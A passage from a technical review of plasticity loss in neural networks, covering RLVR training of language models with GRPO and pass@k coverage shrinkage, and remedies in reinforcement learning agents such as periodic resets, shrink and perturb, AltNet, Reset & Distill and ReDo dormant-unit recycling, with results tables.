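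In agents, the results depended on the replay ratio. Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, was trained on 57 Atari games at the usual ratio of 0.25. Repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate gave better results than resets or a constant rate, but about the same final scores as lowering the rate once. At this ratio, the benefit seems to come from spending enough time at useful learning rates, and later increases in the rate add little.

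At a ratio of 1, on 20 games, DQN with a learning rate that cycled between 0.000001 and 0.0000625 beat both constant rates in several games but was unstable in others, such as Seaquest. Scores improved consistently, and often by a lot, when Lyle and colleagues stopped the cycles after 40 million frames and continued at the low rate. Stopping after 8 or 20 million frames worked nearly as well on average. They compared this schedule only with constant rates and with cycles that never stopped, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the repeated increases and how much from ending at a low rate. The results for agents are all scores, so they show that the remedy carries over from classifiers to agents, but not that it works by replacing old features.

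### Pre-training as early experience

Developers often finish training a language model by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and each correct answer earns a reward of 1. A common algorithm for this, GRPO, has no critic. It compares each answer's reward r with those of the other answers to the same problem:

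advantage = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on those it could already solve. They usually measure this by pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p,

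pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another 2 per cent of the time. Its average pass@1 is 26 per cent and its average pass@128 is 96 per cent. If training raises the first problem to 90 per cent and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45 per cent but pass@128 falls to 50 per cent. Researchers in this area call such a drop "coverage shrinkage".

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, attribute it to a primacy bias, with pre-training as the early experience. They first modelled the process on a small scale with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They pre-trained a classifier on digits whose frequencies followed Zipf's law, with the i-th most common digit appearing in proportion to i<sup>−1.2</sup>, so the most common digit made up about 41 per cent of the data and the rarest about 2.6 per cent. They then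 trained the classifier with GRPO, rewarding correct guesses.

Pass@k fell when this second stage used mostly common digits or all digits equally. When it used mostly rare digits, pass@k rose at first, then fell as the network forgot the common ones. Pass@k did not fall in networks that began GRPO with random weights. With a more skewed pre-training set, the network also took longer to learn the rare digits and changed fewer of its weights.

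The random start is the right control, and it shows that pre-training caused the shrinkage. Legacy features are one possible reason. Another is poor exploration, which could occur whatever the state of the features. A pre-trained classifier may give the correct label for a rare digit such a low probability that it hardly ever picks that label, and so gets almost no reward to learn from, whereas a random network starts with roughly equal probabilities for all ten labels.

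### Are these language models in the lazy regime?

Nguyen and colleagues then took released language models and computed a first-order approximation of each around the model it started from. They measured how far each model's predictions differed from those of its approximation using the KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions.

| Starting model | Trained model | Method | KL divergence | Weights unchanged |
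|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B | GRPO | 0.06 | 53.8% |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepCoder-1.5B | GRPO | 0.125 | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Polaris-4B | DAPO (similar to GRPO) | 0.052 | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | GRPO | 0.042 | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Supervised | 17.946 | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Supervised | 12.73 | 2.8% |

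The approximation is very accurate for the models trained by reinforcement learning and useless for the two trained on written examples. Reinforcement learning also changed the hidden-layer features much less. The share of unchanged weights is a weaker indicator, since for Qwen3-8B-Base it differs by only about 10 percentage points between the two methods.

These results are strong evidence that RLVR, as developers usually run it, is close to the lazy regime. They also count against the claim that pre-training is the cause. Two models in the table start from Qwen3-8B-Base and share its pre-training. Supervised training took one of them far from the lazy regime, so pre-training cannot have made the base model too rigid to change. The difference must come from the second stage of training, but the comparison doesn't show which part of that stage is responsible, because the models differ in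 data and training settings as well as in method.

Supervised training can be nearly lazy too. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same approximation to predict the results of different fine-tuning choices. It makes the approximation hold by penalising fine-tuning that departs from it, and cites evidence that the approximation sometimes fails without such a penalty.

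Noise in the rewards is another possible explanation. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, found that most weights change at a nearly constant rate during RLVR. A straight line typically explained about 80 per cent of the variation in a weight over time, compared with about 40 per cent in supervised training. The pattern held when they increased the learning rate tenfold and when they changed the optimiser. When they added noise to supervised training, the median share explained by a straight line rose from 43 to 58 per cent. They argue that a reward for the final answer gives little information about any single word, so only patterns that occur in many successful answers stand out from the noise, and the model keeps moving in their direction.

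The movement is regular enough to predict. Wang and colleagues alternated 20 real training steps with 100 steps of extrapolation. Using only 180 real steps, they matched the score of a model trained for 1,100 steps on a set of competition problems.

Weights can move steadily in one direction and still change the features a great deal, so a straight path through time isn't the same as the lazy regime. The two accounts overlap, since Wang and colleagues assume lazy training in their mathematical argument. But if noisy rewards favour common patterns, easy problems would gain most even in a model that pre-training had not harmed.

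### Easy problems and hard ones

To test whether training improves performance most on easy problems, Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. They discarded the problems that the trained model never solved in 64 attempts and grouped the rest by how often it solved them. They then trained a new copy of the original model on each group. The copies improved clearly on easy problems but barely on hard ones, even when they trained only on hard ones.

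Training on hard problems was nevertheless better for pass@128, given here in per cent on three test sets. The Qwen models trained for 512 steps, and Nguyen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct:

| Model | Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| Qwen | All | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Qwen | Easy | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
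| Qwen | Hard | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |
| Llama | None | 61.0 | 51.4 | 91.3 |
| Llama | All | 50.4 | 51.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama | Hard | 57.8 | 51.6 | 89.1 |

Training on hard problems did less damage to both models than training on the full set, but the evidence that it expands what a model can solve is weak. Qwen's gain on MATH-500 was one problem in 500, Llama fell below its untrained score on two of the three tests, and each result comes from a single training run.

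When Nguyen and colleagues extended Qwen's training on hard problems from 512 to 2,048 steps, its overall pass@128 fell and the first-order approximation began to fail. But pass@128 kept rising on problems the original model had never solved. A second set of attempts would inevitably solve a few of these by luck, but luck wouldn't make pass@128 climb steadily, and training on the full dataset did not have the same effect.

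They use this to reconcile earlier findings. On familiar mathematics, a model forgets easy problems while it learns hard ones, so the total number it solves can fall. On unfamiliar tasks it has little to forget, so long training can expand the set of problems it solves. The explanation is plausible and fits their data, but it is mainly about forgetting, which is a different problem from an inability to learn.

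GRPO itself may explain why the model improves so little on hard problems. If all the sampled answers to a problem are wrong, the mean reward and every advantage are zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 16 answers per problem, so for a problem that the model solves 1 per cent of the time, all 16 are wrong in 85 per cent of cases. They found smaller gradients on harder problems, as one would expect if this were happening. It would happen even in a model with no tendency to keep its old features.

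The analogy with agents is therefore loose. Nikishin and colleagues described agents that overtrained on a small sample and did worse than a fresh network given the same data. Pre-training uses a very large and varied sample. A language model with random weights would almost never write a correct solution to a MATH problem, so it would have almost nothing to learn from. Pre-training therefore greatly improves plasticity here, if plasticity is defined by comparison with a fresh network. A closer parallel is the language model that made 200 updates on one small batch before its normal training and was still worse at the end. Nguyen and colleagues' argument does not involve inactive units.

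### Plasticity in longer language-model training

Language models can lose some of their ability to learn if ordinary pre-training continues long enough. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters (excluding word embeddings) on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens, or word pieces, of each. After each cycle through the eight languages, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle, and recorded how quickly the copy's loss fell.

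The two smallest models got worse at learning Vietnamese straight after the first cycle. Larger models improved for a while before they declined, and the 83-million model began to decline only after its seventh cycle. The changes were small, mostly a few per cent or less. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues estimate that the decline begins after T blocks of 5 billion tokens in a model with P parameters, where

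T = 0.000013 · P^0.83

Doubling a model's size would delay the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and after about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Both figures are extrapolations well beyond the largest model the researchers trained. They also compared each model with itself after one cycle rather than with a fresh network, so a model in decline may still have learned Vietnamese faster than it would have from scratch.

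Three of the smaller models also declined when all eight languages were mixed together throughout, though the 27-million model took longer, so sudden changes of language are not the only cause. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, found that networks lost much less plasticity on image and artificial text tasks when they moved from one task to the next in small steps, for instance through training on a growing share of the new task's examples. But gradual change can still cause lasting damage, as it did with Igl and colleagues' growing dataset.

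Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also counted dormant units, using a threshold of 0.01. In the 53-million model, more than 95 per cent of the units in one layer became dormant, and in the 106-million model, nearly 80 per cent of one layer did. The 12-million model lost the most plasticity, but its number of dormant units did not increase after the fifth cycle, while its ability to learn Vietnamese kept getting worse.

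## Resetting layers and whole networks

A new SAC agent learned quickly from the replay buffer of an agent that had failed. Based on that result, Nikishin and colleagues proposed a training method that reinitializes the agent's weights at regular intervals but keeps its replay buffer. The method raises scores considerably, especially at high replay ratios. It is weaker as evidence about why agents stop improving, because reinitializing the weights removes several kinds of damage at once.

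### The procedure

Each reset gives the chosen layers new random weights and sets the optimiser's running averages for those weights to zero. The replay buffer is unchanged. Training then continues as usual, with no extra updates to make up for the reset.

| Agent | Input | Layers reset | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | Atari images | Last of 5 | 20,000 steps |
| DrQ | Images of a simulated body | Last 3 of 7, in actor and critic | 200,000 steps |
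| SAC | State of a simulated body | All | 200,000 steps |

SPR (self-predictive representations) is an agent built on Rainbow that also learns to predict the features its network will compute for future states. It has no separate target network. SAC and DrQ each have two critics and target networks, and a reset replaces all of them. If the old target networks stayed, the new critics would train towards the old estimates.

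Keeping the replay buffer is essential for recovering after a reset. When Nikishin and colleagues also emptied DrQ's buffer at each reset, the agent had to learn almost from scratch. With the buffer intact, SAC on cheetah-run regained its previous performance within a few thousand steps. Resetting the optimiser made almost no difference, because Adam's running averages adapt quickly.

The right number of layers to reset depends on the task. Resetting SPR's whole network noticeably hurt its performance, and Nikishin and colleagues suspect this is because useful features take longer to learn in Atari than in the control tasks. In DrQ, resetting the critic mattered most. Resetting a random half of the weights worked no better than resetting the last layers, and sometimes worse. Restoring the agent's original weights worked about as well as drawing new ones, so the problem was not an unlucky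 initialization. The first reset usually brought the largest gain, but the agent needed more on some tasks, and Nikishin and colleagues recommend three to ten resets per run.

### Scores with and without resets

The table gives interquartile means with 95 per cent confidence intervals. On Atari, a score of 0 matches random play and 1 matches a human player.

| Agent | Benchmark | With resets | Without resets |
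|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | Atari 100k | 0.478 (0.46–0.51) | 0.380 (0.36–0.39) |
| SAC | DeepMind Control | 656 (549–753) | 501 (389–609) |
| DrQ | DeepMind Control | 762 (704–815) | 569 (475–662) |

SPR improved on 18 of the 26 games. Its mean score rose from 0.58 to 0.91, much more than its interquartile mean did, but more than half of the rise in the mean came from one game, Up N Down.

These are the best scores each agent reached over several settings, so the two columns do not compare like with like. SAC did best with resets at 9 updates per step, and without them at 1. Holding the other settings at their defaults gives a clearer picture of SAC:

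| Updates per step | With resets | Without resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 401 | 500 |
| 9 | 628 | 459 |
| 32 | 651 | 301 |
| 128 | 584 | 149 |
| 256 | 520 | 39 |

At one update per step, resets lowered the score, although the intervals overlap. The agent probably made too few updates between resets to relearn, only 200,000 compared with 6.4 million at 32 updates per step. At high numbers of updates per step, resets prevented most of the collapse. The best score with resets was 30 per cent above the best without, but the agent made 32 times as many updates to reach it.

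Resets also helped more when the agent used longer n-step targets. Such a target adds up n actual rewards before relying on the network's own estimate. For n = 3 it is

r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + γ³ max Q(s₃, a)

A larger n makes the target depend less on the network's errors but more on chance. SPR gained up to 40 per cent from resets at n = 20 and nothing at n = 3. SAC, at 9 updates per step, gained 37 per cent at n = 1 and 50 to 60 per cent at n = 3 and n = 5. Nikishin and colleagues had predicted that resets would help more at larger n, reasoning that noisier targets make it easier to overfit early data. But besides adding noise, a larger n ties the target more closely to actions that older policies chose.

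The benefit varied by task. On cheetah-run, resets caused only brief dips in performance, while on hopper-hop and humanoid-run the agent recovered after each reset and then passed its previous level. The largest gains were in DrQ's two failures described earlier, on the pole task with rare rewards and on walker-stand, where resets raised the return from close to zero to close to the best possible.

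### More updates, more frequent resets

Nikishin and colleagues fixed the number of environment steps between resets. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier* (2023), D'Oro, Schwarzer and colleagues instead fixed the number of updates, so agents with a higher replay ratio reset more often. They argued on a conference poster that a network loses some of its ability to learn with every update, so at a high replay ratio it uses up that ability before the agent has collected enough data.

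The SAC version of the method in the software library nnabla-rl resets every 2.56 million updates by default. An agent with 32 updates per step would reset every 80,000 steps, and one with 128 would reset every 20,000. An agent with one update per step would never reset in a run of 1 million steps, which avoids the loss shown at that ratio in the table above.

The SAC version replaces every network. *Performance Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Sequential Experimental Design* (2025), which applies this version to choosing experiments, notes that training after a reset is close to offline learning because the new networks start with a large store of recorded data. The agent still collects new data. The survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) reports that D'Oro and colleagues took the replay ratio as high as 128. For SPR, they reached 16 without a loss of performance,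 using full resets for the later layers and shrink and perturb for the layers that process images.

### Shrink and perturb

Ash and Adams devised shrink and perturb for classifiers that receive their training data in instalments. Before training on each new instalment, they change every weight θ to

θ ← λθ + p

where λ is between 0 and 1 and p is a small random number with mean zero. Reinforcement learning researchers usually describe the same operation as moving each weight part of the way towards a freshly initialised weight φ:

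θ ← (1 − α)θ + αφ

If a weight is 0.80 and its newly drawn initial value is −0.10, moving the weight 20 per cent of the way towards the new value gives 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × (−0.10) = 0.62. Moving it 50 per cent of the way gives 0.35, and a full reset gives −0.10.

Shrinking the weights of a ReLU network keeps much of what it has learned. In a three-layer network without biases or batch normalisation, multiplying every weight by 0.8 multiplies every output by 0.8³, or 0.512. Outputs of 50 and 40 become 25.6 and about 20.5, so a classifier still picks the same class, but with less confidence. Ash and Adams found that moderate shrinking also did little harm to ordinary networks with biases, and that performance dropped only when the multiplier, λ, fell below 0.6.

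In a warm-started network, new examples produced much larger gradients than familiar ones. Shrink and perturb made these gradients more similar in size and let the network learn faster than one starting from scratch. Shrinking alone cannot revive a dead unit, for the same reason that weight decay cannot. If the unit's inputs stay fixed, only the random perturbation can revive it.

Changes to its outputs harm a critic more than a classifier, because a critic's training depends on the values themselves and not just on which is highest. This matters little in the SPR version, because it fully resets the later layers, which turn features into values, and partly preserves only the features.

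### Larger networks with harder resets

*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) introduced BBF, which builds on this agent with a larger network. Each reset moves BBF's image-processing layers 50 per cent of the way towards random weights, compared with 20 per cent in D'Oro and colleagues' agent, and this stronger reset improved performance. BBF resets every 40,000 updates, which at its usual 8 updates per step is every 5,000 environment steps, or about every six minutes of play.

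BBF also changes its training targets after each reset. Over the first 10,000 updates, it lowers n, the number of steps of real rewards in each target, from 10 to 3 and raises the discount factor from 0.97 to 0.997. The larger n helps the new layers learn quickly at first, and the smaller n makes their later learning more accurate.

BBF's final interquartile mean on Atari 100k was 1.045, against 0.631 for D'Oro and colleagues' agent. Removing resets clearly hurt BBF's performance, but so did removing several other components, such as weight decay and the prediction task inherited from SPR. We can therefore infer little about the effect of resets alone from the total gain.

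A longer experiment in *Bigger, Better, Faster* bears more directly on why agents stop improving. Schwarzer and colleagues trained BBF, plain SPR, and D'Oro and colleagues' SPR variant with resets for 1 million steps at 2 updates per step, and continued the resets throughout. BBF stayed well ahead. The other two stagnated, and the variant with resets gradually lost its lead over plain SPR. Resets had helped the variant learn faster from little data but did not keep it from plateauing.

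### Resets in recent agents

Those scores are several years old, and more recent agents differ in whether they reset at all. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, kept BBF's resets in an agent that trains five BBF networks and averages their value estimates. With 2 updates per step and five runs per game, it scored 0.96 on Atari 100k, compared with 0.84 for a single BBF network. Widening one BBF network to a similar total size lowered the score to 0.72, so resets alone did not make the larger network work. Feigenbaum and colleagues did not test their agent without resets, so it is unclear whether it needs them.

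In continuous control, some newer designs work well without resets. *SimBa* (2024) introduced the normalised architecture that later showed dormancy at large sizes, and tested it with SAC at 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates per step. Performance rose with the number of updates per step even without resets, and resetting everything every 500,000 updates raised it further. The paper reports that BRO, a competing agent with large, regularised critics, learned almost nothing useful at any update ratio without resets.

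CrossQ, a variant of SAC that uses batch normalisation, works without resets at moderate replay ratios. The *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* survey reports that Palenicek and colleagues added weight normalisation, which keeps the effective learning rate stable, and trained the agent reliably at up to 5 updates per step without resets. D'Oro and colleagues reached a far higher ratio of 128.

Another way to reduce the need for resets is to make fewer updates. *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (2024), which introduced BRO, found that a 5-million-parameter version with 1 update per step outperformed a 1-million-parameter version with 15. The larger network also trained five times faster, because a computer can process a wide layer in parallel but has to make updates one after another.

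These results suggest that resets and normalisation fix some of the same problems, but the overlap is not complete, since SimBa was already normalised and still improved with resets.

### Avoiding the drop after a reset

An agent with an entirely new policy acts badly until it has relearned the task. In a simulator it loses some reward, but a robot or a car could do damage. Nikishin and colleagues suggested training the new network on stored data before letting it act, or mixing its actions with the old network's for a while.

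Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents*, proposed keeping several agents and resetting them in turn. With two agents and an interval of 200,000 steps for each, one of them resets every 100,000 steps. In every state s, each agent k proposes an action aₖ, and the ensemble picks one at random with probability proportional to

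exp(Q(s, aₖ) / α)

Here Q is the critic of the agent that has gone longest without a reset, and α controls how strongly the choice favours high values. If that critic gives the experienced agent's action a value of 50 and the new agent's a value of 40, and α is 5, the ensemble takes the experienced agent's action 88 per cent of the time.

Kim and colleagues tested the ensemble on nine DeepMind Control tasks, the 26 Atari 100k games and five tasks from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds that require a lot of exploration. It beat both the ordinary agent and the agent with plain resets, even at low replay ratios where plain resets did little. In a test with an algorithm that must respect safety limits, the ensemble earned more reward than plain resets and broke the limits less often. Some of the gain may come from having several different policies rather than from the resets. The method also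 relies on the critic that has trained longest since its last reset, which is the most likely to have overfitted or diverged.

A newly reset agent in the ensemble can still act occasionally, but in *AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026) a network never acts straight after a reset. AltNet uses two networks that share a buffer. One acts and learns while the other only learns. At each switch, AltNet resets the acting network's weights and makes it passive, and the other network starts acting. With 1 update per step, the networks switch every 100,000 steps, so a reset network trains for that long before it acts.

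Maheshwari and colleagues compared the methods on four DeepMind Control tasks at 1 and 4 updates per step, with ten runs each. They measured the average return over the whole of training, which counts temporary drops against an agent. The results for two of the tasks, with 95 per cent intervals, were:

| Task and updates per step | SAC | Plain resets | Reset ensemble | AltNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
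| Cheetah, 1 | 614 (592–637) | 527 (497–554) | 595 (567–624) | 656 (631–681) |
| Cheetah, 4 | 534 (437–621) | 618 (599–638) | 597 (580–614) | 719 (694–741) |
| Quadruped, 1 | 377 (297–461) | 568 (540–595) | 608 (592–623) | 618 (596–639) |
| Quadruped, 4 | 241 (214–269) | 686 (662–710) | 715 (702–727) | 702 (686–718) |

On the cheetah task at 1 update per step, plain resets did clearly worse than no resets, but AltNet did not. Across the eight combinations of task and ratio, AltNet's interval was entirely above SAC's in six, plain resets' in five and the reset ensemble's in two. So its main advantages over the ensemble are that it is simpler and avoids the drops. AltNet did almost as well with two smaller networks that together had as many parameters as one SAC network, so extra capacity does not explain the results.

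### When the old data are gone

All of these methods depend on stored experience. When Maheshwari and colleagues reduced AltNet's buffer from 1 million transitions to 400,000 on quadruped-run, its performance declined. PPO keeps no buffer, and its performance on Ant, a simulated four-legged body, collapsed after each plain reset. AltNet did nearly twice as well as ordinary PPO on Ant because its passive network could learn from the acting network's fresh data.

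When an agent learns several tasks in turn, a reset permanently erases its skill at the first task if the replay buffer no longer holds data from that task. Without a reset, however, the old weights can interfere with learning a new task.

*Reset & Distill* (Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues, 2024) reports an example from Meta-World, a collection of tasks for a simulated robot arm. SAC and PPO could both learn to push an object past a wall when they started from scratch. When they had first learned to sweep an object into a hole, both failed completely at the pushing task in 3 million steps. Several methods for preserving plasticity, including reinitialising dormant units, did not solve the problem. Yet the agents did much better on the next task, closing a window. Ahn and colleagues therefore attribute the failure to negative transfer, where learning one particular task makes another harder to learn,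 rather than to a general loss of plasticity. On the definition used here it is also a loss of plasticity, but only some new tasks would reveal it.

Their solution is to separate learning from remembering. An online actor and critic learn each task and then get entirely new weights before the next. A second, offline actor never resets and never acts during training. It learns by imitation, with the loss

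KL(online actor ‖ offline actor) + KL(offline actor ‖ earlier actors)

The first term uses data from the current task to teach the offline actor the new skill. The second uses a small saved sample of states and action probabilities from each earlier task to keep the offline actor close to what it did before.

On a sequence of tasks chosen for severe negative transfer, SAC with ordinary continued training succeeded on new tasks 50 percentage points less often than agents that learned each task from scratch, while with Reset & Distill the gap was 4 points. Success on earlier tasks fell by 50 points with continued training and by about 1 point with Reset & Distill. A rival method that only imitated its earlier behaviour forgot equally little but did 51 points worse on new tasks than a fresh start, so preventing forgetting had not made the network better at learning.

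Ahn and colleagues also tried giving the reset network access to features from the network that stored the old skills. The reset network struggled with the pushing task again, although its own weights were new, so damaged weights can't explain the failure. The legacy features that Igl and colleagues proposed for classifiers seem a better explanation.

### What a successful reset proves

If an agent improves after a reset, its old weights were holding it back. The network wasn't simply too small, since the new one is the same size. But the improvement doesn't show what was wrong with the old weights, because a reset changes several things at once. When Maheshwari and colleagues tracked SAC during training, its weights grew, its dormant units accumulated and the rank of its features fell. AltNet's resets reversed all three together. A reset also removes overfitting and value estimates that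 have diverged.

In the SPR agent, Nikishin and colleagues reset only the last layer, which turns features into values. A dead unit in an earlier layer keeps its incoming weights, so this reset does not revive it directly, and the immediate benefit must come from something else. This is good evidence that resets can help without repairing inactive units, at least in that agent.

Large weights also seem to be an incomplete explanation. Nikishin and colleagues tried L2 regularisation and dropout, which is meant to reduce overfitting, in normal training. SAC scored 412 with L2 regularisation and 219 with dropout, compared with 501 with neither. DrQ also did worse with each. These results do not rule out large weights or overfitting as causes, because both methods also restrict useful learning. Value divergence is not the only cause either, since resets still helped SAC somewhat when Hussing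 and colleagues kept its critic's features at unit length.

When Maheshwari and colleagues stopped AltNet's resets after 400,000 steps on quadruped-run, performance declined, even though the buffer was already large and varied. Damage apparently continues to build up later in training, which the primacy bias does not predict in its narrow sense, where only a small first sample of data is harmful. However, stopping the resets also stopped the two networks from alternating, so the decline may have more than one cause.

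Taking turns matters because a reset changes the data as well as the network. A new policy tries different actions and may find rewards that the old one would have missed. Exploration was not the obstacle for DrQ on the pole task, where the buffer already held successes, and AltNet gained nothing from using four networks instead of two. But none of these benchmark comparisons gave the reset and unreset agents exactly the same experience. Plasticity injection comes closer to isolating the network's effect, because it gives a network fresh parameters without immediately changing its predictions. Reinitialising only the dormant units is a narrower test of the dormant-neuron explanation.

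## Resetting individual units

Resetting a whole layer also erases units that were working well. Sokar and colleagues proposed ReDo, short for "recycling dormant neurons", which gives new weights only to units with a low dormancy score. ReDo improves DQN considerably, especially at high replay ratios. It is less clear that inactive units had held the agent back, because other ways of choosing which units to reset work as well or better, particularly in newer networks.

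### The ReDo algorithm

An agent with ReDo trains as usual, but at regular intervals it also carries out these steps in every layer:

1. Run a batch of states through the network and calculate each unit's dormancy score, which is its average output relative to the layer mean.
2. Select every unit whose score is at or below the threshold τ.
3. Draw new incoming weights for those units from the distribution that supplied the network's initial weights.
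4. Set their outgoing weights to zero.

For DQN, Sokar and colleagues ran this procedure every 1,000 training steps, using 64 states. They set τ to 0.025 at the default replay ratio and to 0.1 in most other tests. For SAC, they used τ = 0 and an interval of 200,000 steps.

At τ = 0, recycling a unit leaves the network's predictions on those 64 states unchanged. The unit adds hv to the input of a unit in the next layer, where h is its output and v is the outgoing weight. This product is zero before recycling because h is zero, and zero afterwards because v is zero. If τ is above zero, the unit may have been contributing a little, so the predictions may shift slightly. Even at τ = 0, predictions can shift on states outside the batch. A unit that responds to one state in a hundred has a 53 per cent chance of outputting zero on all 64 random states, and ReDo would then reset it.

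Because its outgoing weights are zero, a recycled unit can't start adjusting its incoming weights straight away. For a unit with a single outgoing weight v, the gradient for the incoming weights w is

∂L/∂w = v · δ · 1[z > 0] · x

where x is the unit's input and δ is the error signal arriving from the next layer. This gradient is zero as long as v is zero. The gradient for v itself is h · δ, which is not zero if the new unit responds to the state and the prediction is wrong. So v has to move first.

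Suppose the new unit outputs 2 and feeds straight into a prediction that is 3 too low, so δ = −3. With a learning rate of 0.01, plain gradient descent raises the outgoing weight v from 0 to 0.06 and leaves the incoming weights w unchanged. The prediction is now 2.88 too low, and at the next step the gradient for w is 0.06 × (−2.88) · x, or about −0.17x, so w starts to change too.

Sokar and colleagues also tried giving recycled units random outgoing weights, which avoids the delay but immediately changes the network's predictions. On five Atari games, DQN did worse with these random weights. Scaling the new incoming weights to match those of the active units made little difference.

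### Scores with ReDo

Sokar and colleagues repeated their replay-ratio experiment with ReDo, training DQN on 17 Atari games for 10 million frames, a twentieth of the usual length. Plain DQN got worse as the ratio rose from 0.25 to 2, but DQN with ReDo avoided the collapse and benefited from the extra updates. ReDo also helped at high ratios with 3-step targets or a larger residual network in place of DQN's. They found the same with DrQ(ε) on the 26 Atari 100k games at ratios of 1, 2, 4 and 8.

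Another test held the number of updates constant, so agents with a higher replay ratio trained on fewer frames. With ReDo, an agent trained at a ratio of 1 for 2.5 million frames scored almost as well as one trained at 0.25 for 10 million. Without ReDo, the agent with the higher ratio did clearly worse.

ReDo also did better than the two simpler remedies from the dormancy measurements, lowering the learning rate and widening the network. At a replay ratio of 1, it beat DQN with a quarter of the usual learning rate, and a network of normal width with ReDo far outscored one four times as wide without it. Wider networks gained more from ReDo than from width alone.

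On DemonAttack, ReDo raised the average effective rank of the last hidden layer only from 449 to 471, a smaller change than one might expect from these scores. Sokar and colleagues call this measurement preliminary.

SAC had gained nothing from ReDo at the usual network size, perhaps because the network had spare capacity, so narrower networks were also tested on Ant. At half width, the average return was 3,964 without ReDo and 4,472 with it. At quarter width, it was 2,016 without ReDo and 2,115 with it. The gains are in the expected direction, but with five runs each and a spread of up to 953 points, they could be chance.

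### Comparison with layer resets and weight decay

Sokar and colleagues compared ReDo with periodic resets of DQN's last layer and with weight decay on the 17 games at a replay ratio of 1. They tried four reset intervals and four strengths of weight decay and kept the best of each, so both baselines had a fair amount of tuning. Resets and weight decay scored about the same, and ReDo scored higher than either.

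Resetting the last layer doesn't directly revive dead units in earlier layers, so ReDo's advantage over resets fits the dormancy explanation. But ReDo also disturbs the agent less, which alone could explain the difference.

The result for weight decay seems to conflict with the findings of Nikishin and colleagues, who reported that L2 regularisation neither rescued a primed SAC agent nor improved SAC in normal training. The choice of agent probably explains most of the disagreement. When Sokar and colleagues tested SAC, both weight decay and full resets lowered its performance in most environments. Weight decay may therefore help DQN on Atari without helping SAC on simulated bodies. Dormancy also doesn't easily explain why weight decay helps DQN as much as resets do, since weight decay can't in general revive a dead unit. It may prevent some units from dying, or help for an unrelated reason,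 such as keeping the effective learning rate up.

### Recycling random or active units

Sokar and colleagues tested whether the dormancy score is needed, or whether injecting any new units helps, by recycling the same number of units with the lowest scores, with the highest scores, or picked at random. Every 1,000 steps they recycled a preset share of units, which started at 10 per cent and fell to zero by the end of training. Performance collapsed when they recycled random or highly active units.

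The score therefore identifies units that an agent can do without. The test is weaker evidence of why recycling dormant units helps, because the other two versions were so destructive. Each check replaces about 5 per cent of the units on average, and a run of 2.5 million steps has 2,500 checks, so random selection would replace each unit about 125 times. Few agents could learn under those conditions, whatever caused the original plateau.

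They also ran the test with the utility measure from an algorithm called continual backpropagation. This measure worked about as well as the dormancy score.

### Continual backpropagation

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, describe continual backpropagation as ordinary training plus a slow, steady replacement of the least useful units. They estimate how much each unit contributes to the next layer with a running average:

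uᵢ ← 0.99 uᵢ + 0.01 · |hᵢ| · (sum of the absolute outgoing weights of unit i)

This measure and the dormancy score can rank units differently. Suppose a layer's mean output is 1. A unit with an average output of 0.05 and outgoing weights that add up to 40 has a utility of 2, while a unit with an average output of 1.5 and outgoing weights that add up to 0.1 has a utility of 0.15. ReDo at τ = 0.1 would replace the first unit because its output is low, even though it strongly affects the next layer. Continual backpropagation would instead replace the second unit, which is more active but has little effect on the next layer.

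The two algorithms also replace units at different rates. ReDo replaces every unit that scores below its threshold, which may be none or most of a layer. Continual backpropagation replaces a fixed fraction, even if every unit is useful. At a rate of 0.00001 per step, a layer of 512 units loses about one unit every 200 steps. Both algorithms give new units random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights. In continual backpropagation, a new unit's utility is therefore zero, so the algorithm protects it from replacement for a set number of updates. ReDo doesn't need this protection, because its score doesn't depend on the outgoing weights.

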